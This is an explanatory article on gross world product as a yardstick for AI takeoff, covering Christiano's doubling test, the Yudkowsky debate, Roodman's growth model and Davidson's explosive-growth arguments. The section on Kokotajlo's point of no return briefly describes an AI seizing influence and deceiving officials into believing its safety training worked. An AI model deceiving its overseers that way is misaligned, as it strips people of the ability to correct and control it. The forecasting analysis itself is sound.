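# Gross World Product as a Yardstick in AI Takeoff Forecasting

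## What is gross world product, and how does it separate a slow AI takeoff from a fast one?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists calculate it by adding up every country's gross domestic product (GDP), so it is also called world GDP. Nominal GWP values output at that year's prices, so it rises when prices rise, even if output stays the same. Real GWP is adjusted for price changes, so it measures the quantity of output. Forecasts about AI nearly always concern real GWP, and so do the growth rates below.

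The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes estimates of gross world product (GWP) twice a year, most recently in its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026). On those figures, nominal GWP will pass $128 trillion by the end of 2026 at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). That is about $20 trillion more than in 2023, a rise of nearly 6% a year. After adjusting for inflation, the IMF expects growth of a little over half that rate, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Nordqvist's *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (2026).

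AI forecasters took up GWP because they wanted a yardstick for what they call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. They usually talk in doubling times instead of growth rates. If output grows at a rate g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which gives:

| Growth per year | 3% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 41% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
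| Years to double | 23 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |

The world economy currently doubles about once a generation. Several of the other columns have become common reference points. The 30% column is one mostly because of Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quotes her definition of "transformative AI" as software that raises the world economy's growth rate tenfold, assuming people use it wherever doing so would be profitable. Ten times the current 3% is 30%, and Tom Davidson, another forecaster, sets his threshold for "explosive growth" at the same rate.

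People often drop the assumption when they repeat Cotra's definition, which changes its meaning a good deal. With the assumption, the definition concerns what the software could do. An AI system could qualify as transformative even if measured growth stayed at 3% because most firms had not yet adopted it. The definition therefore does not require a year of 30% growth in the statistics.

### Christiano's doubling test

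Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known criterion in February 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling and so on. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins because a year in which output doubles normally sits inside a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles. Without that condition, almost any takeoff would count as slow.

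Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds AI powerful enough to double world output in a year, someone will probably build a worse version, because worse versions are easier to build. That version would still be enormously useful, and might raise growth to 50% a year. He guesses that the gap between the two would be years, rather than months or decades. He thinks the history of technology mostly supports this reasoning, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

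"Slow" is an unfortunate word for this view. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, which no living person has seen the world economy do, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, the world looks fairly ordinary until shortly before the most powerful systems arrive. In Christiano's slow takeoff it is already in upheaval by then. For any given arrival date, then, a slow takeoff means that AI has larger effects sooner. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent on this question, calls that phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the powerful systems to arrive later too. Measured from today, the large effects may not come sooner at all. That is a fair complaint about the slogan, but it leaves the claim about the order of events untouched.)

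In a hypothetical example, world output grows by 3, 10, 20, 25, 30, 60 and then 100% in successive years. Over the four years from the 10% year to the 30% year, output multiplies by 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30, or about 2.1. That four-year doubling ends a year before the 100% year starts, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3, 4, 5, 6 and then 100%, output grows by only 19% in total over the four years before the jump, so the takeoff is fast.

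If growth stays at 5% a year until AI destroys humanity, the human economy never doubles in a year. The test depends on whether a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, so it can't classify this takeoff as slow or fast. Yudkowsky expects roughly this outcome. He noted that one could count the machines' own activity as world output, in which case an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days would produce a one-year doubling and the takeoff would be fast.

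A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* offers a simple model of how quickly AI would have to grow for takeoff to count as fast. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of that size, so AI growth alone has very nearly doubled the total over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output completes this four-year doubling before the one-year doubling starts, so takeoff is slow.

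This economy passes the test for slow takeoff only narrowly. If human output grows at 3% a year and AI output quadruples each year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about half as much as people do. World output has by then grown by about two-thirds over the preceding four years, which is short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. Both economies grow smoothly, with no breakthrough or hidden threshold. A fast result therefore does not necessarily mean that AI progress was discontinuous, even though many people treat the test as a test of continuity.

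### Has anything like a fast takeoff happened before?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined the historical record in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It used the GWP estimates on Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, the researchers checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years, n, without first completing a doubling in 4n years or less.

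They found two cases, both very old. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, it doubled in 6,000 years, and an earlier doubling within 24,000 years looks unlikely. At the rate of growth just before that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualify. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, scaled up to centuries.

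Christiano had believed that no plausible precedent would meet his threshold, and he agreed that he had been wrong when he learned of this result. He remains skeptical of the numbers and expects later revisions to soften the ancient accelerations. His skepticism is reasonable, because the series for the distant past combines population estimates with an assumption that output per person barely changed. The two precedents are therefore guesses about how fast the population grew. They show that a fast takeoff would not be entirely without precedent in the record, but they are too weak a basis for estimating how likely one is.

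### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for decades that AI may kill everyone, went through Christiano's argument piece by piece. Christiano then joined the conversation and replied.

Yudkowsky disputes the inference that if a slightly worse AI comes first, a slightly smaller effect on the world will also come first. Some processes have thresholds. A nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 is almost identical in design to one with a factor of 1.001, but the reaction dies out in the first and runs away in the second. Similarly, chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano had addressed the chimpanzee example in 2018, when he argued that evolution was never selecting for economic usefulness but engineers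 will be, so useful intermediate systems should appear. Yudkowsky thinks this reply overlooks how a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities at once, which is what he takes the example to show.

Yudkowsky also doubts that useful AI would noticeably raise GDP. He says a vaccine takes about a day to design but years to get approved for sale. Governments could raise output enormously by opening borders and letting people build houses, but they choose not to. Even flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. He also expects adoption to be slow. He imagines that the company that ends the world could also have built a true self-driving car, but that everyone dies a few years before regulators would have approved it. He therefore expects GWP to stay on trend until the world ends.

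On thresholds, Christiano argues that AI should overtake human researchers at about the time it becomes as fast as they are. At some point AI will double the speed of AI research. The next doubling may take six months, and the one after that three. He sees no reason to expect AI to contribute little until it can double its own abilities in ten seconds. If a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first.

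On regulation, he listed things AI could help make: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some jurisdictions might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries tend to make almost exactly the same regulatory mistakes.

The arithmetic of world output supports Yudkowsky's point here more than either of them mentioned. China produces about 17% of GWP, according to figures charted by Voronoi. If China alone let AI operate freely in its economy while the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, Chinese output would have to grow more than sixfold in four years for GWP to double. AI could therefore radically transform a few permissive countries without doubling GWP in four years.

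Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff is very likely if people hold back from using AI to speed up AI research and then one day change their minds. He would also move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because his own argument relies on a crowded field in which nobody can get far ahead.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano suggested that GWP would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth plainly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's story. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world ended. Nothing has settled their disagreement since. Growth of 3.1% in 2026 fits both views, because Christiano would expect it before takeoff begins and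 Yudkowsky would expect it even on the day before everyone dies.

### Kokotajlo and the point of no return

Yudkowsky's case depends on a particular picture of how AI will develop. Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion while assuming much less. He argues that the time that matters for planning is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before any visible disaster.

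The point of no return and faster GWP growth would each follow from some set of AI abilities, after some delay. For the two to arrive together, the abilities would have to be closely related and the delays similar, and Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that they are. He also argues that if all the important abilities arrive at once, takeoff is probably so abrupt that watching GWP is silly. If they arrive separately, the ones that speed up economic growth could come before or after the ones that determine who controls the future.

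He lists many ways humans could lose control of AI before GWP growth speeds up, and one of the better ones depends on cost. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to direct a political faction. Taking power can also be faster than economic growth. New products need testing, factories and customers, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad intentions might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, at a time when many respected people were already saying so. Rival governments might also hoard their best systems, keeping AI that could have raised GWP off the market.

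Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. In David Roodman's long GWP series, output in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Many non-Western societies had probably passed the point of no return a century or more before GWP growth accelerated.

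Kokotajlo warned against relying on the Industrial Revolution analogy. After readers challenged it in comments on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote that it supported part of his case less than he had thought. The example shows that power can change hands while world output stays on trend, but it cannot show that AI would follow the same order, and Christiano disputes that it would. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replied that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than past products, so companies will have time to deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but was not persuaded.

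The disagreement is over whether an AI system can spread through the economy before its successor is built. Christiano expects that it can. Past technologies give some reason to doubt this. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have argued that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required such costly reorganization that their first effect may have been to lower output. But AI might help with its own rollout, which none of those machines could do.

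Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether small failures give warning, whether AI systems are diverse, whether people are alarmed, whether many groups share the lead, and whether the world has already become strange. A takeoff could be slow by his definition and fast by Christiano's, or the reverse. For example, a government project might build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI outmaneuvers its opponents almost at once but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so GWP later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's criterion makes that a slow takeoff, even though the point of no return passed before growth picked up.

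Descriptions of Kokotajlo's own work still use growth rates. In 2026 his team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox write that even this slowdown would involve economic growth "roughly doubling every year". The phrase is ambiguous. If the growth rate doubles each year, from 3% to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96%, output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff is slow. If output itself doubles every year, the classification depends on growth in the years just before, and takeoff could count as fast despite the deliberate delay.

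### Measuring capability instead

In 2023 Davidson proposed measuring takeoff by the time between when AI can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and when it can do 100%. This measure doesn't use GWP. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Cotra all gave feedback on the underlying *Takeoff speeds report*.

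Like Cotra's definition, Davidson's measure concerns what AI could do, so slow regulators and cautious firms do not distort it. It can also be used if growth stays at 5% until a catastrophe, a case the doubling test cannot handle. AI may still have taken some number of years to go from 20% to 100%, and a short interval would count as a fast takeoff whatever happened to GDP.

The drawback is that no statistical agency publishes the figure. Somebody has to judge, job by job, whether an AI system could do the work if an employer let it, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too. Kokotajlo's worry also applies here, because weighting jobs by economic value does little to identify which of them matter for gaining power. The skills of a political strategist could easily fall within the first 20%.

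## Does the history of gross world product point to another acceleration?

Growth of 30% a year would be ten times today's rate, but the growth rate of world output has risen tenfold before. Davidson points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that, on the usual estimates, the rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, the next tenfold rise would come within decades.

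David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how seriously to take this extrapolation. He explained his results for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The mathematics is in a technical paper from the same month, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

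### Estimating output in 10,000 BCE

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people, each living on $400 a year in 1990 dollars, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Total output that year is therefore $1.6 billion. The series ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

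The early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The income figures come from Maddison, who made estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for a growing number of later dates. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. That assumption sometimes gets the direction of change wrong. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

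J. Bradford DeLong, whose figures AI Impacts used, had filled the gaps differently, by applying the relationship between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries to earlier times. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453. One widely used population database has a margin of error, by its compilers' estimate, of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman therefore gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

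### Why the model reaches infinity

Under exponential growth, an economy grows at the same percentage rate whatever its size. Roodman's model lets the rate depend on size:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is GWP and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the rate rises as output rises, and growth is superexponential.

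The economic case for a positive B is that any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a machine. Roodman's example starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double each input. Twice as many workers and machines, each twice as productive, make four times the output. People then have four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36.

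To solve the equation, collect the y terms on one side and integrate, starting from output y₀ at time zero:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is positive, the quantity in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Because the exponent is negative, output goes to infinity at that time. An exponential curve also grows without limit, but it is finite on every date.

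Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. All the doublings after the first, though infinite in number, would take about 43 years in total. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* contains a similar estimate, equivalent to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

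### What random shocks add

History also has plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman added a term for steady depreciation, δY, and a random one:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The dW stands for a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so good and bad luck both compound. In one batch of 20 simulated histories, all starting from the real output of 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman borrowed the form of the random term from finance because it makes the equation solvable, but he concedes that it may misjudge how random history is.

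Roodman had hoped that adding random shocks to his model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but they made almost no difference. His preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median year of explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years, and its probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories.

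That probability assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. The chance that it is wrong is far larger than 10^−69. The date is also less firm than the margin of 16 years suggests. When Roodman included guesses about output back to 1 million BCE, the median moved to 2060, or to 2041 if he used only one observation per decade after 1950. Raising or lowering all the early figures according to their margins of error kept the median between 2043 and 2050. But this test moves every early figure in the same direction, so it doesn't show what would happen if the estimate for the year 1 were too high and the one for 1500 too low.

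### The model and recent growth

In the version of the model without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate at any time is 1/(B × years left until the explosion). An explosion in 2047 implies growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year, so the model's rate is nearly twice the real one. For 2026 the model implies 8.7%, while the IMF expects 3.1%.

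The gap arises because the equation calculates growth from the size of the economy alone, without using its recent growth rate. Starting the same formula from 3% growth in 2019 would put the explosion around 2080.

Roodman found the same problem with a stricter test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated forward. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, while all four observations since 1990 were low. Growth was faster than the model predicted from earlier data during the industrial revolution, and has been slower than it predicted in recent decades.

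The forecast date has also moved later. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moved it to 2047. With DeLong's figures, which also end in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

An earlier forecast of this kind has now failed outright. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar equation to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found a B close to 1. They predicted, evidently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

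The curve held up surprisingly well for decades. In 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994. When B is 1, population has to double each time the remaining time halves, so to stay on the curve from 1994 it needed to double by about 2010 and again by 2018.

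World population came nowhere near the doomsday equation's prediction. Annual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, above the roughly 1.7% the equation implied for that year, and has since fallen by about half. Growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. The world average fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–20. The economist Oded Galor argues that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

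GWP growth has slowed less than population growth because income per person kept rising, so forecasters have continued to fit curves to GWP that reach infinity at a finite date. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put that date at 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and output. But the earlier population forecast is a reason for caution about all such curves. Its curve had matched two thousand years of estimates, and it failed because families changed their behavior in a way the equation left out.

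### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different description of the same history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He modeled the economy as passing through three modes of growth, doubling every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The growth rate stays steady within a mode and jumps when a faster mode becomes large enough to dominate. His model missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best simple curve that reaches infinity at a finite date missed by 10%.

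In Hanson's model, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those ratios gives a next mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this mode might well arrive within a century. But two ratios are very little to extrapolate from, and growth has fallen short of the model's industrial mode, which implies nearly 12% a year and was supposed to overtake the older mode in 2020.

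Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that the ancient data can support either story. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the claim that growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which the economist Michael Kremer made famous in 1993. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman uses the same estimates for that period. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data based on radiocarbon dating, which if anything fit the smooth curve slightly worse. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this continued an older trend, and that a one-off transition explains the data at least as well.

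In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1, because output still reaches infinity if B is 0.55. That is correct, but it doesn't improve the data, and Roodman granted that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to beat informal argument. He also found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all of those episodes are in the past.

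Paul Christiano, who proposed the doubling test, also answered Garfinkel. He accepted that the population estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by enough to erase the apparent speed-up over the following 1,500 years. But he still thought smooth acceleration was the simpler hypothesis, and he pointed out that growth kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. Davidson's reply to this kind of argument is that one slow transition between 1500 and 1900 would look much the same.

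Another of Hanson's jumps would also take growth far above 30% a year, so the choice between a curve and jumps matters less for the future than it might seem. Forecasting no such acceleration means assuming that the jumps have stopped, and Davidson says anyone who believes this should explain why. That is fair, although two or three jumps in all of history are too few to tell when another is due.

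### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson argues that the curve fits the distant past better than the last century because, for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, people in developed countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. More output then made people richer without increasing their number, so this feedback loop broke and growth stopped accelerating. The worldwide timing fits this explanation reasonably well, as world population growth peaked in 1968 and GWP has fallen progressively further behind Roodman's predictions since 1960.

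Kremer found some evidence for the older loop by comparing five regions that had been isolated from each other. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Davidson thinks the loop probably mattered, but that the industrial revolution also involved changes that a smooth curve leaves out.

Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't think anyone should trust those dates by default, because they depend on the workforce still expanding with output. The dates would deserve more trust if AI systems could replace human workers.

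### Roodman's own reading

Roodman does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast either, because he takes the infinity as a sign that the equation is being used outside the range where it works. Inventions take time to spread, people change how they invest, and the economy needs energy and materials. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes to the model, simulated output took off and then crashed.

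Roodman concludes from the result that the world economy is unstable. It could explode, with AI as the most plausible cause, or collapse. Standard growth models look stable largely because economists assume that technology and the workforce grow at steady rates, for reasons outside the model. When Roodman let output affect both, steady growth almost never occurred.

He argues that giving his model even a little weight should widen anyone's range of forecasts. Expected future output in the model is infinite, so any forecast that gives the model some weight also has infinite expected output. This argument is too strong, because it holds even for a weight of one in a billion. A forecaster still has to decide how much weight the model deserves, which depends mainly on whether anything will restore the loop between output, workers and ideas.

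## Could advanced AI make the world economy grow by 30% a year?

Advanced AI is the obvious candidate for restoring that loop, because people with more money could buy more of it. In his full 2021 report, Davidson estimates at least a 10% chance that this will push GWP growth above 30% a year by 2100. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), his summary for general readers, gives a central estimate of about 25%, and an appendix to the full report gives about 30%. He thinks growth is more likely to slow down, with a probability of around 40%.

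Davidson gives three arguments that growth this fast is possible. First, growth has sped up enormously before, and economists disagree about why, so they shouldn't rule out another acceleration. Second, the feedback loop between people and ideas would restart if AI could stand in for people. Third, many ordinary models of 20th-century growth produce explosive growth once they include machines that can replace workers.

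### The loop between output, workers and ideas

In a simplified version of Davidson's example, every 100 new ideas about farming let the land feed twice as many people. A small population takes 3,000 years to think of the first 100. The population then doubles and finds the next 100 in 1,500 years. After it doubles again, another 100 ideas take 750 years.

After the loop broke, extra output still led to more machines, but machines need people to run them. A billion new laptops would make many workers more productive, but the ten-billionth would go unused. If the same factories could also produce AI systems that use laptops as well as people do, there would be no shortage of users. Extra output could then lead to more workers again, some of whom would do research.

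Two equations show when this makes growth accelerate. They come from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments:

Y = A·K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ)·R^λ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of inputs that investment can increase, and R is spending on research. The exponent β measures how much output depends on K. In the second equation, φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research spending helps. A permanent 1% rise in research spending eventually raises technology by about λ/φ percent.

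Suppose output rises by 1% and society spends the extra output in the usual proportions, so K and R each rise by 1%. The extra K raises output by β percent, and the extra research eventually adds another λ/φ percent. Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ is more than 1, because each round of growth is then bigger than the last. If the sum is less than 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a rising population, keeps it going.

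The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 how quickly ideas have become harder to find in the United States, and their figures put λ/φ at about 0.32. β therefore has to exceed 0.68 for the sum of the two to exceed 1. With human workers, K is only capital, which earns about 40% of income, so β is about 0.4 and the sum is only 0.72. If AI can do all the work, K includes labor as well, and β is close to 1. Even if land accounts for a tenth of production, the sum is 1.22. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimates are fairly far off, provided that AI can do all the work.

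### Robots that build robots

Growth could reach 30% even if research stopped. Suppose robots can do every job, including making more robots, and let K be the value of all the robots and other machines. Output is then

Y = A·K

where A is now the output that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. If society reinvests a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, K grows by s·A·K − δ·K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

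g = s·A − δ

In rich countries today, capital is worth very roughly three times annual output, so A is about 0.33. If society reinvested a quarter of output and 5% of machines wore out each year, growth would be 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3%. For 30% growth with the same reinvestment and wear, A has to be 1.4, because 0.25 × 1.4 − 0.05 = 0.30. The average machine would then have to produce output worth its own cost about every nine months. If society reinvested half its output, the machine could take 17 months. But if machines lasted only three years, as AI chips might, and society reinvested a quarter of its output, they would have to pay for themselves in about five months.

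A lot depends on what an artificial worker costs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version of this model, which also has no technological progress, growth passes 30% if the equivalent of one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output reinvested. If a fifth is reinvested, the threshold is $15,000. They estimated that the actual cost was also about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. That estimate assumes a computer performing 10^15 operations a second, one researcher's best guess for the human brain. If the brain's equivalent is 10^16, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. At the recent pace, prices would take about eight years to fall tenfold. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, and industrial welding robots cost around $100,000 each.

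### Tasks that AI cannot do

The argument is weaker if AI can do most jobs but not all. Davidson gives the example of a cheese sandwich that takes a worker one minute to make the bread, one to make the cheese and one to put them together. If machines take over the bread and cheese at almost no cost, all the workers can switch to assembly, and output triples. Better bread machines can't raise output any further, because each sandwich still takes a worker one minute to assemble.

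Something like this has happened to farming. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, mentions a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. This barely matters for GDP, because corn has become so cheap. Agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. People spend the savings on things that machines are still bad at producing, so those things increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.

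The severity of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plentiful goods or tasks can replace scarce ones. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce ones eventually limit total output. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson assumed an elasticity of two-thirds and found that output would quadruple. In Davidson's formula, Jones's 50% rise corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37.

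Neither figure is enough to tell whether growth would be explosive, because that also depends on how fast automation happens. Quadrupling output in five years requires growth of 32% a year, but quadrupling it over twenty years requires only 7%.

Davidson's formula also leaves out the workers who move to the remaining tasks, as the sandwich makers did. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes them. If a fraction f of tasks resists automation and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

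f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With f at 10% and σ at one-half, output rises 100-fold. With more pessimistic values, f at 25% and σ at one-third, it still rises eightfold, which would take about eight years at 30% growth. But the formula assumes unlimited AI labor for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could simulate at most 100 million workers, so the full gain would require many more chips.

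Some tasks might stay human because customers want a human. Davidson mentions carers, athletes and priests. He doubts that this would prevent explosive growth, because spending on human services would have to crowd out nearly all other spending, and rival groups are unlikely to let their spending on resources and weapons shrink to nothing. His argument seems right about the very long run, but regulation, habit and awkward physical jobs could all keep f high for the first few decades.

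### Harder ideas, steady growth and physical limits

The equations already account for falling returns to research, so these returns aren't a separate objection if AI does all the work, but they are a serious objection if AI does only the research. With people still producing all the goods, β is zero and the sum is 0.32, so automating research would raise growth only temporarily. Davidson replies that automated researchers would work on automating everything else. He also notes that returns are far better in the fields that matter most for making AI cheaper, with the estimates he uses equivalent to a λ/φ of about 5 for computer hardware and 7 for machine learning software.

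Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. This is some reason to expect AI only to keep the trend going, but the trend may have depended on conditions that won't last. Davidson's preferred explanation is that the number of researchers rose exponentially, which made up for ideas becoming harder to find. That can't continue once populations stop growing, so he expects growth to slow without AI.

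The steady record is better evidence about timing. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for signs of an approaching growth explosion in US data up to 2014. He found none in five of them, and the other two implied a date around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that growth would explode before 2040. When he adjusted Roodman's extrapolation to start from recent growth and give old data less weight, the median date for explosive growth moved to 2093.

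Physical limits leave room for a short period of explosive growth, though not for a century of it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, so even if land use had to grow as fast as output, there would be room for about 16 years of growth at 30%.

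Regulation could cause a longer delay, but Erdil and Besiroglu think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. They point out that Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got them out.

Davidson argues that a single permissive country would be enough, but that country would have to grow much faster than 30% a year. If a country with 1% of GWP doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, world growth would pass 30% in the seventh year.

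### Benjamin Jones's exchange with Davidson

Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely. He distrusts the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before, since the ratio depends on a guess about growth in the distant past. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History clearly shows only that growth can increase by about three percentage points. Davidson agrees that this weakens the argument, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%.

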